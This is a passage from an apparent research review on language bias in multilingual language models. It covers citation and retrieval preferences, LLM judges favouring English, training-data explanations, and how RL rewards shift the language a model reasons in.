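For questions in English, all six models cited less accurately when the right document was in another language. Their average drop was about 8 points for Spanish, 9 for French, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. The drop was larger when the document was in the middle of the list than when it came first or last.

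English was the prompt language in that test, so the drop could reflect a pull toward English, toward the prompt's language, or both. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the test with the question and the sentence in each of the eight other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the question's language and the rest were in English.

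Putting the right document in the question's language instead of English raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points when the other documents were in English, and by 1.5 points when they were in the question's language. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose 0.2 points in one case and fell 1.4 in the other, so neither language had a clear advantage for that model.

These results allow a rough estimate of the two pulls. Let P be the advantage of matching the question's language and E the advantage of being in English. An English document has both advantages when the question is in English. When the question is in, say, Korean, a Korean document has P and its English version has E. Averaged over all the models and languages,

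P + E = 13.1
P − E = 3.0

so P is about 8 points and E about 5. This assumes that the two advantages simply add up and stay the same from test to test, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It does show how models can lean toward English and toward the prompt's language at the same time.

P may reflect how easily the model matches words more than how much it trusts a document. The sentence that needs a citation is in the question's language, so a document in that language shares words with it and is easier to identify as the source. The swap test has less of this problem because the model only has to find a name.

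Another experiment used 231 English questions from a different dataset, each paired with a relevant document and an irrelevant one on a related topic. Accuracy generally fell when only the relevant document was in another language, and rose when only the irrelevant one was. The researchers conclude that language can outweigh relevance, but a drop in accuracy shows only that language has some influence. Language outweighs relevance only if the model picks the irrelevant document more than half the time.

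### What the retriever finds

A generator can't cite a document that the retriever never passes on. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured the retriever's preference by translating documents and checking whether they rose in the ranking. For one question, the score is

MLRS = 100 × Σ max(r_d − r′_d, 0) / Σ (r_d − 1)

where r_d is the original rank of document d and r′_d is its rank after translation. The sums cover every document that was not already in the question's language, and the final score is an average over all the questions. For example, suppose three such documents start at ranks 2, 5 and 9 and end at 1, 3 and 9. They have risen by 3 places in total, out of a possible 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, so the score is 23.

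The scores below come from BGE-M3, an open retrieval model.

| Question in | Documents translated into the question's language | Documents translated into English | Best result for any other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 56.0 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 45.0 | 45.3 | 36.5 |
| French | 43.2 | 47.2 | 37.3 |
| Korean | 41.2 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Portuguese | 39.2 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

In most rows, the question's language did clearly better than every other language except English, though for Portuguese questions, Portuguese was barely ahead of Spanish. English did at least as well as the question's language in every row.

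The score doesn't count documents that fall in the ranking, so even random reshuffling would give a positive number. The differences within a row are therefore more useful than the scores. These differences also depend on the translations, which came from a small translation model. Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with better translations by GPT-4o mini, and describe the results as consistent with the main ones. But for Korean questions, Korean now scored higher than English, 47.2 to 42.6. Poor translation into Korean may have caused English's lead in the main test. For French and Spanish questions, English stayed ahead.

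Their evidence about generators is weaker. They had each generator answer the same question in eight languages from the same documents, and measured its "preference" for a language by how close in meaning its answers in that language were to its answers in the others. Languages written in the Latin alphabet scored highest, and a language scored only slightly higher when it matched the question's language. Answers in French, Italian and Spanish might agree because the languages are closely related, regardless of which documents the model relied on.

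An earlier study, *Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2024), tested both retrieval and generation on the same invented facts. It used 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, written in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Hindi. On average, 68% of the top ten retrieved documents were in the question's language, compared with about 20% for an even mix of the five languages. The generators, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, received one document in the question's language and one in another language. They drew on the first in 42% of answers and the second in 30%, and combined both in only 9%.

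The generators favored the document in the question's language when the documents contradicted each other on the point at issue, following it 35% of the time and the document in another language 12% of the time. When only one document contained the answer, they used it about equally often whether it was in the question's language (41%) or another language (40%).

When neither document was in the question's language, the models favored English. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference in *Not All Languages are Equal*, where they gave six models eight documents, each in a different language and with a different answer. The models usually relied on the English document most, although Alibaba's Qwen2 models used the Chinese one more than the other models did.

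### Judging answers

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others. This task resembles AutoCAP's vote more than citing documents does, because the judge chooses between finished answers. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on 11,478 exam questions in English and 14 other languages. Each judge was given a right answer and a wrong one and told to pick the better one, ignoring the language of the answers.

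In the main test, one answer was in English and the other in a second language, such as Korean. The preference for English, for a question in language q, is

Pref(q) = Acc(q, right answer in English) − Acc(q, right answer in Korean)

A judge that ignored language would score about zero. One that picked the right answer 90% of the time when that answer was in English and 70% of the time when it was in Korean would score 20 points. Comparing the scores for English and Korean questions shows whether the prompt's language also matters.

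The judges mostly favored English answers when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in the second language. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, still almost always favored English. M-Prometheus-14B, which its developers trained as a multilingual judge, almost always switched to the second language. Prometheus 2, another specialized judge, favored English for some languages and not for others. Overall, the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question. The GPT-5.1 result is less certain than the rest because Zhou and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in only one order, and judges often favor the answer in a particular position.

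The judges might prefer English simply because its wording is the most familiar to them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. In their most detailed analysis, of M-Prometheus judging English against Chinese, preference and the difference in perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). Perplexity and the answers' languages together explained more than perplexity alone, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The estimate is noisy because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite the answers in each judge's style before the researchers could compute perplexity.

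*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, June 2026) tested instead whether a model's verdict stays the same when the whole comparison changes language. Yin took 419 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then translated the instruction and both answers into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English. The four judges were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

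In Yin's data, changing the language flipped 10.7% to 14.4% of the judges' verdicts. Changing only the order of the two answers, with the comparison kept in English, flipped about as many (9.3% to 15.0%).

| Judge | Verdicts that flip, English to Chinese (%) | Verdicts that flip, answers reordered in English (%) | Right verdicts in English (%) | Right verdicts in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
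| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.4 | 15.0 | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1 | 10.3 | 87.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1 | 9.3 | 89.5 | 86.5 |

More verdicts flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures in Chinese were about 10% and 4%. Some of these mistakes may have come from the translations, which GPT-4.1 mini produced, because a translator can easily fix or blur the small error that makes one answer worse. After Yin removed 19 suspicious items, 9.1% to 13.8% of the verdicts still flipped, but the checks covered only missing text and changed numbers. A paraphrase in English would have been a good further control.

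These flips show that the judgments are unstable, but they can't show a preference for one language, because both answers were always in the same language. To test for a preference, Yin had the judges compare each good answer with its Chinese translation and allowed ties. DeepSeek called a tie 97.5% of the time and Claude 82.3%, with the other two judges in between. When the judges chose a version, they picked Chinese more often than English. Claude chose the Chinese version in 15.0% of all comparisons and the English version in 2.6%.

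Yin's results conflict less with Zhou and colleagues' than they appear to. Zhou's judges had to pick one of two answers, so even a slight bias could decide a hard question, whereas Yin's judges could call a tie. The studies also used different models. Yin's test did not vary the language of the instruction, so it can't show whether the judges' bias would follow the prompt's language.

### What this means for the voting weights

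The strongest independent support for Zheng and colleagues comes from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models they ran AutoCAP on. In the swap test, its pull toward the prompt's language was about 16 points, above the average for the 12 models. In the citation test with non-English questions, it was 4.9 points more accurate when the right document was in the question's language than when all the documents were in English. It would not be surprising if the model also gave a higher voting weight to the question's language.

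Even so, in AutoCAP the model assigns weights to languages before it has reasoned in them, whereas in all the tests of conflicting facts, citations and judging, the model was given text to read.

The closest experiments on a model's own output don't settle the question. When Gao and colleagues had models judge their own answers, the models favored English, but the questions were also in English, so the models may have been favoring the prompt's language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that a model could use a Chinese chain of thought to answer a Telugu question with little trouble. But they gave it only one chain at a time, and the pull toward the prompt's language in *Faux Polyglot* was strongest when the model had to choose between two conflicting texts.

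For a question in Indonesian, the pull toward the prompt's language would work against the pull toward English, and which is stronger seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.2 usually followed English text even when the question was in another language. When the question was in any language other than English, Llama 3.1 8B followed the English text less than half the time, so it is more likely than GPT-5.2 to overrate reasoning in Indonesian.

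## Does uneven training data explain the pull?

Researchers usually blame training data for both the pull toward the prompt's language and the pull toward English. It can explain both only because it involves two separate causes. Most training documents are in a single language, so a model learns to continue in the language of the text so far. Languages also have very unequal shares of the data, which makes a model better at some than at others.

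### What each cause predicts

Take an invented training set of 900 English documents and 100 Indonesian ones, in which 2% of the documents in each language switch to the other partway through. If each document counts as one choice to stay or switch, a model that matches this data continues an Indonesian text in Indonesian with probability

P(Indonesian next | Indonesian so far) = 98/100 = 98%

The calculation doesn't use the English documents, so the answer would still be 98% with 500 documents in each language. The imbalance should make the model better in English, but not more likely to switch out of Indonesian.

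Later training can reverse the prediction even if the pretraining data stays the same. Suppose the model is trained on 1,000 more examples, all of which include reasoning. In 900 of them, both the prompt and the reasoning are in English. The other 100 have Indonesian prompts, but 95 of those have English reasoning. A model that matches these examples reasons in Indonesian on only 5% of Indonesian prompts.

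If all 1,000 prompts were in English, the examples would fit both "reason in English" and "reason in the language of the prompt", so the data alone would not show which rule the model learned. Outsiders often can't tell whether a real model was trained this way because, as Mofakhami and colleagues point out, the developers of many large open reasoning models don't disclose the languages of their reasoning data.

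The 2% in the illustration is realistic. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched web text for documents that combine English with another language. These made up 2.8% of all documents for German, 2.4% for French and 1.6% for Spanish. But the rate could be higher among documents in the smaller language. In the illustration, 18 English documents and 2 Indonesian ones switch. If 10 of each switched instead, the chance of staying in Indonesian would fall to 90%, so an imbalance in the training data can have some effect in this way.

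Shao and colleagues also trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, on equal amounts of English and German. When asked to translate English sentences into German, the model trained on all the documents wrote German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without the mixed-language documents did so 43.6% of the time, and most of its other outputs were in English. Restoring only the documents that contain translations raised the rate to 89.7%, while restoring only those that alternate between languages raised it only to 45.2%.

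The two languages had equal shares, so an uneven mix can't explain this failure to switch, which came from the kind of documents in the data. Scores on tests of German understanding hardly changed. This suggests that a model's ability in a language and its tendency to write in it can vary separately, though the models scored near chance on some of those tests. Shao and colleagues report the output language only for translation out of English, so the model may have been staying in the source sentence's language or defaulting to English whatever the source.

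### Share of the data and accuracy

MGSM, the mathematics test that many of these studies use, comes from *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). Professional translators signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation, then translated 250 English problems into ten other languages. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve.

The researchers tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a version of GPT-3. They knew each language's share of PaLM's training data. In the results below, both models reasoned in the language of the question.

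| Language | Share of PaLM's data (%) | PaLM accuracy (%) | GPT-3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| French | 3.3 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Spanish | 2.1 | 56.8 | 40.4 |
| Japanese | 0.38 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| Thai | 0.04 | 52.8 | 10.8 |
| Bengali | 0.006 | 46.0 | 6.4 |
| Swahili | 0.005 | 35.2 | 11.2 |

PaLM did better in Thai than in French, though it was trained on about one-eightieth as much Thai. Across the ten languages other than English, the correlation between PaLM's accuracy and the logarithm of a language's share of the training data is about 0.5, or about 0.2 without Swahili. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability may not depend primarily on a language's presence in the data. GPT-3's results don't fit that conclusion well, since it averaged 34.7% in the six better-represented languages and 7.2% in the other four. The weak correlation may therefore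 be peculiar to PaLM.

Either way, the scores measure how well the models can reason in a given language, not which language they would have chosen, because worked examples in the prompt showed them which one to use.

A language's share of the training data may also be the wrong thing to measure, because models seem to do worse in a language when they have too little text in it, however much English they are trained on. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, prediction in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the data, then got worse. In a second set of runs, they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top. English could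 then make up 60% of the data with almost no harm to prediction in the other languages.

An equal split is not necessarily ideal either. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes much smaller training runs, on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese, in which a mix moderately weighted toward one language worked better than an even mix.

The content of the last stage of pretraining can matter more than the overall data totals. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model after further pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics in English and Chinese. They fine-tuned both on the same 20,000 English reasoning examples, then tested them on competition problems in nine other languages. When the models reasoned in English, average accuracy was nearly the same, at 80.4%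 for the original and 81.4% for the mathematics version. When they reasoned in the language of the problem, the original averaged 32.3% and the mathematics version 12.6%.

Chinese also fell, from 76.2% to 39.8%, although the extra data included Chinese. The simple account that more text in a language improves reasoning in it can't explain this drop.

### Training mixes and the language inside the model

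Figures on the language mix of real models' training data are incomplete. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) puts Japanese at only 0.1% of Llama 2's mostly English data. Barua and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion in 119 languages, but these totals don't show how much was English or Chinese. This makes it hard to check whether Qwen's occasional reasoning in Chinese matches the language mix of its training data.

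Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its output, to compare Llama 2 with two models built for Japanese. All three had 13 billion parameters.

- Swallow is Llama 2 with 100 billion further tokens of training, 90% of them Japanese.
- LLM-jp trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English.

When the task was to fill a gap in a Japanese sentence, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture in Swallow's, and almost entirely Japanese in LLM-jp's. This broadly supports the idea that training data shapes the internal language, but the languages' shares of the data don't match their shares in the middle layers. Only about 4% of Swallow's training text was Japanese, counting the 2 trillion tokens originally used to train Llama 2, yet it had a visible effect, presumably because it came last.

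LLM-jp is the more informative case because neither Japanese nor English dominated its training data. Internally, Japanese was more probable than English when the model had to produce Chinese, and English was more probable when it had to produce French. Data share alone would have made the two about equally common, so the language of the task also influenced the model's internal language.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds models specialized in Chinese, French and Arabic. Models trained on a balanced mix of languages from the start mostly used their specialized language internally. The exception was Lucie-7B, a French model, perhaps because many English words are also French words. Most of the models that began as English models still relied mainly on English.

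The lens itself is biased toward English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with a method that groups activations by language and identifies which group a new activation most resembles. In Llama 3.1, the lens showed a lot of English in layers where the grouping method pointed to the languages of the task. Differences between models under the same lens are therefore more reliable evidence than the amount of English it shows in any one model.

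All of these models differ in more than their training mix. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the mix alone. They trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English at anything from 20% to 90% of the data, and scored how evenly each internal feature responded to the five:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

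Here pₗ is the proportion of a feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature that responds only to German scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. In every mix, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese without English. A shared middle region therefore doesn't require a dominant language, though a dominant language may still bias that region toward itself. Harrasse and colleagues did not measure which language the models wrote in.

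### How a reward for correct answers can change the language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can lead a model with uneven ability across languages to switch languages. Uneven ability alone doesn't cause the switch. The study used GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

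In an invented example, a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem. It writes six in Ukrainian, of which three are right, and two in English, both right. Each right answer earns 1 point, so the eight attempts average 0.625. The Ukrainian attempts average 0.5, which is 0.125 below the overall average, and the English ones average 1, which is 0.375 above it. Training therefore makes English more likely, although the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. The model may then write three attempts in English on the next problem, and more on later ones.

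The researchers translated GSM8K, the source of MGSM's problems, into five languages and trained three small instruction-tuned models on each translation separately. They measured the share of words in each response that were in the prompt's language. None of the five languages uses the Latin alphabet, so the script was enough to distinguish them from English. The figures below are for GSM8K test problems. The values before training were calculated by subtracting the published changes from the values after training.

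| Prompt language | OLMo 2 1B: words in that language (%) | OLMo 2 1B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: words in that language (%) | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: words in that language (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 | 25.5 → 59.8 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.0 → 69.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 |
| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 | 7.2 → 52.6 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 56.0 → 62.6 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 35.6 → 43.1 |
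| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 | 6.6 → 46.5 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 46.8 → 61.3 | 96.7 → 94.3 | 38.7 → 42.2 |
| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 | 2.5 → 29.7 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 58.3 → 74.6 | 87.2 → 8.3 | 36.6 → 68.3 |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 | 7.4 → 45.2 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 70.9 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 |

The starting values are striking. OLMo 2 trained predominantly on English and was terrible at these problems in other languages, yet it still wrote at least three-quarters of its words in the prompt's language. That is what the 900-and-100 illustration predicts. (A second table in the paper gives a different change for Llama in Ukrainian, which would put its starting share at 98% instead of 83%.)

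After training, seven of the 15 combinations had switched almost entirely to English, an effect the researchers call cross-lingual collapse. In the other eight, the models still wrote more than 80% of their words in the prompt's language. The researchers see a gradient in which languages with less pretraining data collapse more easily. But OLMo collapsed in all five languages, so the evidence for a gradient has to come from the other two models. Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian, and Qwen only in Thai.

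The size of the ability gap doesn't predict the switch either. Before training, Llama solved about 80% of the problems in English, 33 points more than in Korean and 26 more than in Ukrainian, but it switched in the Ukrainian run and not the Korean one. The paper gives one result for each combination, so some may be due to chance. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly Thai, so a large improvement didn't require switching.

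Other runs support the mechanism better:

- Qwen kept writing Korean after 2,000 steps of training on GSM8K (94.0%). When the researchers added harder problems, its Korean share fell to 14.5%, and its accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The pretraining data was the same both times.
- Making Llama's attempts less random during training, by lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, kept 81.2% of its words in Ukrainian. With fewer stray English attempts, there was less English for the reward to reinforce. Accuracy reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%.
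- Adding half of the Ukrainian share to the reward, r = r_correct + 0.5 × share, kept the share at 81.6%. Accuracy reached 62.5%, so about half of the gain over the untrained model survived.
- Training on Ukrainian and Korean together didn't prevent the collapse. Training on Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English did, with 79.6% of words in Ukrainian and 63.5% accuracy.

The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote more than 90% of its words in the prompt's language after the same training in Korean and in Chinese. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes such differences to how strongly English dominates pretraining, and classes Llama and Qwen as not English-dominant because their makers advertise multilingual abilities. That classification is doubtful for Llama, because if Llama 3.2's data resembled Llama 3's, which was only about 8% multilingual, well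 over half of it was probably English. Another difference is that OLMo started out performing worse than Llama and Qwen.

### Preferences that don't follow the amount of data

When two sources conflict, models often favor the language with less training data. Östling and Kurfalı argue that data size alone can't explain their results, because models often chose Turkish text over English. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because their statistical model gives only a 77% probability that Turkish has any advantage over English in the longest texts, and English clearly beats Turkish in the shortest. The preference for Turkish comes mainly from the three Chinese-made models, while the nine Western ones show almost no difference.

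Russian is a better counterexample. It is among the languages with the most text on the web, and Foroutan and colleagues use it as a high-resource language that can help related ones. Yet in the longest texts, when language decided the choice, the estimated odds of a model choosing Turkish over Russian were between about 11 to 1 and 62 to 1. The Cyrillic spelling of the invented names may be partly responsible. In reasoning, however, Russian was one of the few languages that Qwen3-32B kept to on request. The amount of Russian in the data can't explain both results.

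The estimated odds of choosing Chinese over English were about 4 to 1 for the Chinese-made models and 1.3 to 1 for the Western ones, which is consistent with an effect of uneven training data. But only three models were Chinese-made, and most of the 12 have no published figures for each language's share of their training data, so the result shows only a correlation between language preference and country of origin.

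The reinforcement learning experiments show that a reward for correct answers can cause a switch to English. The evidence about pretraining is less direct. Foroutan's and Harrasse's teams varied the share of English in the training data, but they measured prediction, test scores and internal features rather than a preference between languages. The studies that measured that preference compared finished models that differ in many ways. Someone could test the effect of pretraining more directly by taking models like Foroutan's, which differ only in their share of English, giving them the same later training, and recording which language they reason in and which of two conflicting sources they follow.

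## Does fine-tuning remove the pull or redirect it?

Zheng and colleagues trained AdaMCoT so that a model could answer an Indonesian question after reasoning in English. Most later methods instead keep the reasoning in Indonesian when the model would otherwise switch to English. Both kinds of training change the reasoning language, but that alone doesn't show that they have removed a bias. A model that always reasons in the user's language ignores which language suits the question, just as a model that always reasons in English does. Many users would welcome training that makes an English-only model reason in their language, but it replaces a pull toward English with a pull toward the prompt's language.

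### Rewarding a model for staying in the language

A language-consistency reward pays a model, during reinforcement learning, for reasoning in the requested language. DeepSeek made a well-known early use of one in training DeepSeek-R1 (2025). A graded version adds a bonus to the usual reward for a right answer:

R = c + βs

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the share of the reasoning in the requested language, and β sets how much the language matters. Suppose β is 0.5, and a model solves a Korean problem with half of its reasoning in Korean and half in English. Its score is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The score would be 1.5 if the reasoning were all in Korean and 1 if it were all in English.

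Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANG*, use a stricter version:

R = L × F × C

L is 1 if a classifier labels both the reasoning and the answer as being in the question's language, F is 1 if the format is right, and C is 1 if the answer is right. Otherwise each is 0. The half-Korean solution now gets 1 or 0, depending on which language the classifier assigns to the whole chain.

An all-or-nothing reward makes English reasoning worthless, but it also makes rewards rare. Under GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem, the model learns nothing if all eight fail. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in Swahili, all eight attempts will fail 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Fan and colleagues therefore add hints. At first the prompt includes a full worked solution in the question's language, and the model sees a shrinking fraction of it as training goes on:

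p = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

The model receives the whole solution at step t = 0, half of it at step T/2, and none of it from step T onward. The hints stop sooner for groups of languages in which the model starts succeeding early.

They trained four instruction-tuned models on ten languages, with 300 examples per language for imitation and 3,000 per language for reinforcement learning. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. Training covered all of MMATH's languages except Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese.

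| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Trained languages: right (%) | Trained languages: right and in the question's language (%) | Untrained languages: right (%) | Untrained languages: right and in the question's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23.9 | 9.0 | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| Untuned, told which language to use | 22.0 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 21.5 |
| Reward for right answers and format | 28.5 | 5.4 | 29.5 | 0.1 |
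| Language reward added | 26.6 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Language reward and hints (LANG) | 29.2 | 28.1 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

Without a language reward, the tuned model switched to English, much as smaller models had in earlier experiments. Even for Chinese, the share of problems solved in the question's language fell from 21.0% before tuning to 0.7% after. With LANG, the model stayed in the question's language almost every time, including in the four untrained languages, and was about as accurate on this test as the version free to use English.

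However, prompting alone achieved about two-thirds of LANG's improvement. Across all ten languages, telling the untuned model which language to use raised the share of problems it solved in the question's language from 6.0% to 21.1%, compared with 28.6% for LANG. The prompt also lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

The untuned model's default language also varied between tests. On MMATH it got 24.1% of the French problems right, but 0.2% when Fan and colleagues counted only responses in French. On PolyMath the same two scores were 15.4% and 15.2%. The model trained without a language reward varied even more, with all of its right answers in French on PolyMath and none on MMATH. Both tests cover mathematics, so the difference may come from the wording of the prompts. If so, a "collapse into English" depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt might undo it.

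Fan and colleagues report that LANG beat training with the language reward alone by an average of 24.1% on MMATH and 18.7% on PolyMath. Most of the MMATH gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The language reward alone lowered Llama's MMATH score from 10.5% to 6.5%, and the hints raised it to 11.5%, barely above the untuned model's score. For the three Qwen models, the relative gains on MMATH were between 5% and 9%.

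The untuned Llama, one of the two models Zheng and colleagues used, seems to reason in the prompt's language by default, as they asserted without showing, at least when it reaches the right answer. It answered 11.0% of the MMATH problems correctly, and 10.5% both correctly and in the question's language.

### What it costs to stay in the language

The loss of accuracy varies a great deal with the task. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7B distilled R1, a reasoning model that favors English and Chinese, and reported the results in *Budget Alignment*, a blog post they describe as work in progress. They first trained the model to imitate 817 curated chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning on translated math problems, with rewards of 1.0 for a right answer, 0.2 for the reasoning language and 0.2 for the format. Imitation alone raised language consistency to about 99–100%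 in French and Spanish and to roughly 90% in Japanese.

On AIME competition problems, the two steps together raised single-attempt accuracy from 4.4% to 17.9% in Japanese and from 22.2% to 27.3% in French, but accuracy fell in Spanish. Chen and colleagues explain that the untuned model had reasoned in English on the Spanish questions, an advantage that the training removed.

Their multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because a question counts as solved if any of ten attempts is right, and blind guessing among four options would achieve that 94% of the time. On college mathematics in French, the score rose from 76.0% to 98.0% after fine-tuning. The untuned model thus did worse than guessing, perhaps because it repeated the same wrong answers or often failed to give a usable one.

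After the reinforcement learning, which used only mathematics, the ten-attempt score on medical questions fell from 70.1% to 46.6% in French and from 86.6% to 76.6% in Spanish. Averaging the weights of the untuned model with those of models trained only by imitation brought the French score back up to about 76%. The same team had earlier fine-tuned this model on 100 or 250 machine-translated examples, which badly damaged its performance in mathematics. The choice of examples and the added reinforcement learning therefore seem to matter more than whether one fine-tunes at all.

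In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to act as judges, using 100,000 examples in 72 languages. To compare reasoning languages fairly, they made versions of each example with reasoning in English and in the language of the material. They kept an example only if the teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged it correctly in every version.

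English reasoning was still the most accurate after training, but reasoning in the other languages improved the most and ended up better than the untuned models' reasoning in English. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the 14B judge's reasoning in their own languages on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 2.06 to 2.78 for factual accuracy and from 2.05 to 2.67 for logic. The filter makes the comparison fair, but it discards the examples that the teacher could judge correctly only in English, which may be the cases where the choice of language matters most.

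The cleanest estimate of the downside comes from Mofakhami and colleagues, who trained two versions of Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters. The training data was the same except that the reasoning was in 45 languages for one version and all in English for the other. The table gives averages over the languages other than English, with the English-reasoning version first in each cell.

| Test | Reasoning in the prompt's language (%) | Score (%) |
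|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PolyMath) | 0.1 → 94.9 | 18.6 → 11.1 |
| Open-ended writing | 10.5 → 95.2 | 85.3 → 85.8 |
| Following instructions | 7.9 → 96.8 | 52.8 → 50.7 |
| Physical common sense | 28.4 → 98.3 | 72.3 → 70.7 |
| Cultural knowledge and reasoning | 15.2 → 93.8 | 42.6 → 39.8 |

Outside hard mathematics, reasoning in the user's language lowered scores by at most about 3 points. On PolyMath, the model that reasoned in the user's language scored 40% lower than its counterpart. This seems to conflict with LANG, which showed no such drop on MMATH. Mofakhami and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which they suggest would help with hard mathematics. Another possible explanation is that English matters more in long reasoning. Fan and colleagues' 7B model wrote only a few hundred tokens per response on MMATH, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes in a weaker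 language.

Mofakhami and colleagues also conclude that forcing the language at run time cannot replace training. They compared Tiny Aya with a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, using prefilling to force Qwen's language. Qwen then reasoned in the prompt's language 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the test. It scored well below Tiny Aya on open-ended writing (67.7%) but more than twice as high on PolyMath (27.6%). Differences between the two models could explain either result. Prefilling the English-reasoning twin would have been a better test.

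### Languages and tasks outside the training

A model that has learned to match the prompt's language might have learned a general rule or just a list of languages. Mofakhami and colleagues tested this with smaller training runs, in which they varied the number of languages with reasoning examples. They then measured how often the models reasoned in the prompt's language when it was one with no such examples:

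| Languages with reasoning examples, besides English | School mathematics (%) | Following instructions (%) | Physical common sense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 35 | 13 | 21 |
| 10 | 60 | 16 | 42 |

So the rule does generalize, but much better on mathematics than on following instructions. Accuracy hardly changed as they added languages.

Ordinary examples, with answers but no reasoning, were an easier way to spread the habit. Increasing their share of the training mix from zero to 10% raised the rate on school mathematics from 46% to 89% in the languages without reasoning examples, and accuracy from 49% to 67%. At about 40% of the mix, the models began to skip the reasoning. But the ordinary examples included these languages, so the models had practised answering in them. This makes the result weaker evidence of a general rule than LANG's results in four languages absent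 from its fine-tuning.

A model fine-tuned to reason in the prompt's language can also do so on other kinds of tasks without doing them well. M-Thinker-7B is a distilled R1 model that other researchers trained further on mathematics in five languages. In Mofakhami and colleagues' tests, it reasoned in the prompt's language on 96.5% of non-English writing prompts, but its writing scored only 30.0% on them, compared with 90.7% in English. They blame the narrow training. However, they give no score from before that training, so the model may already have written poorly in those languages.

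English also remains a strong fallback. When Mofakhami and colleagues averaged the weights of five separately trained models that had each learned to reason in particular languages, the merged model reasoned entirely in English.

### Letting the model choose

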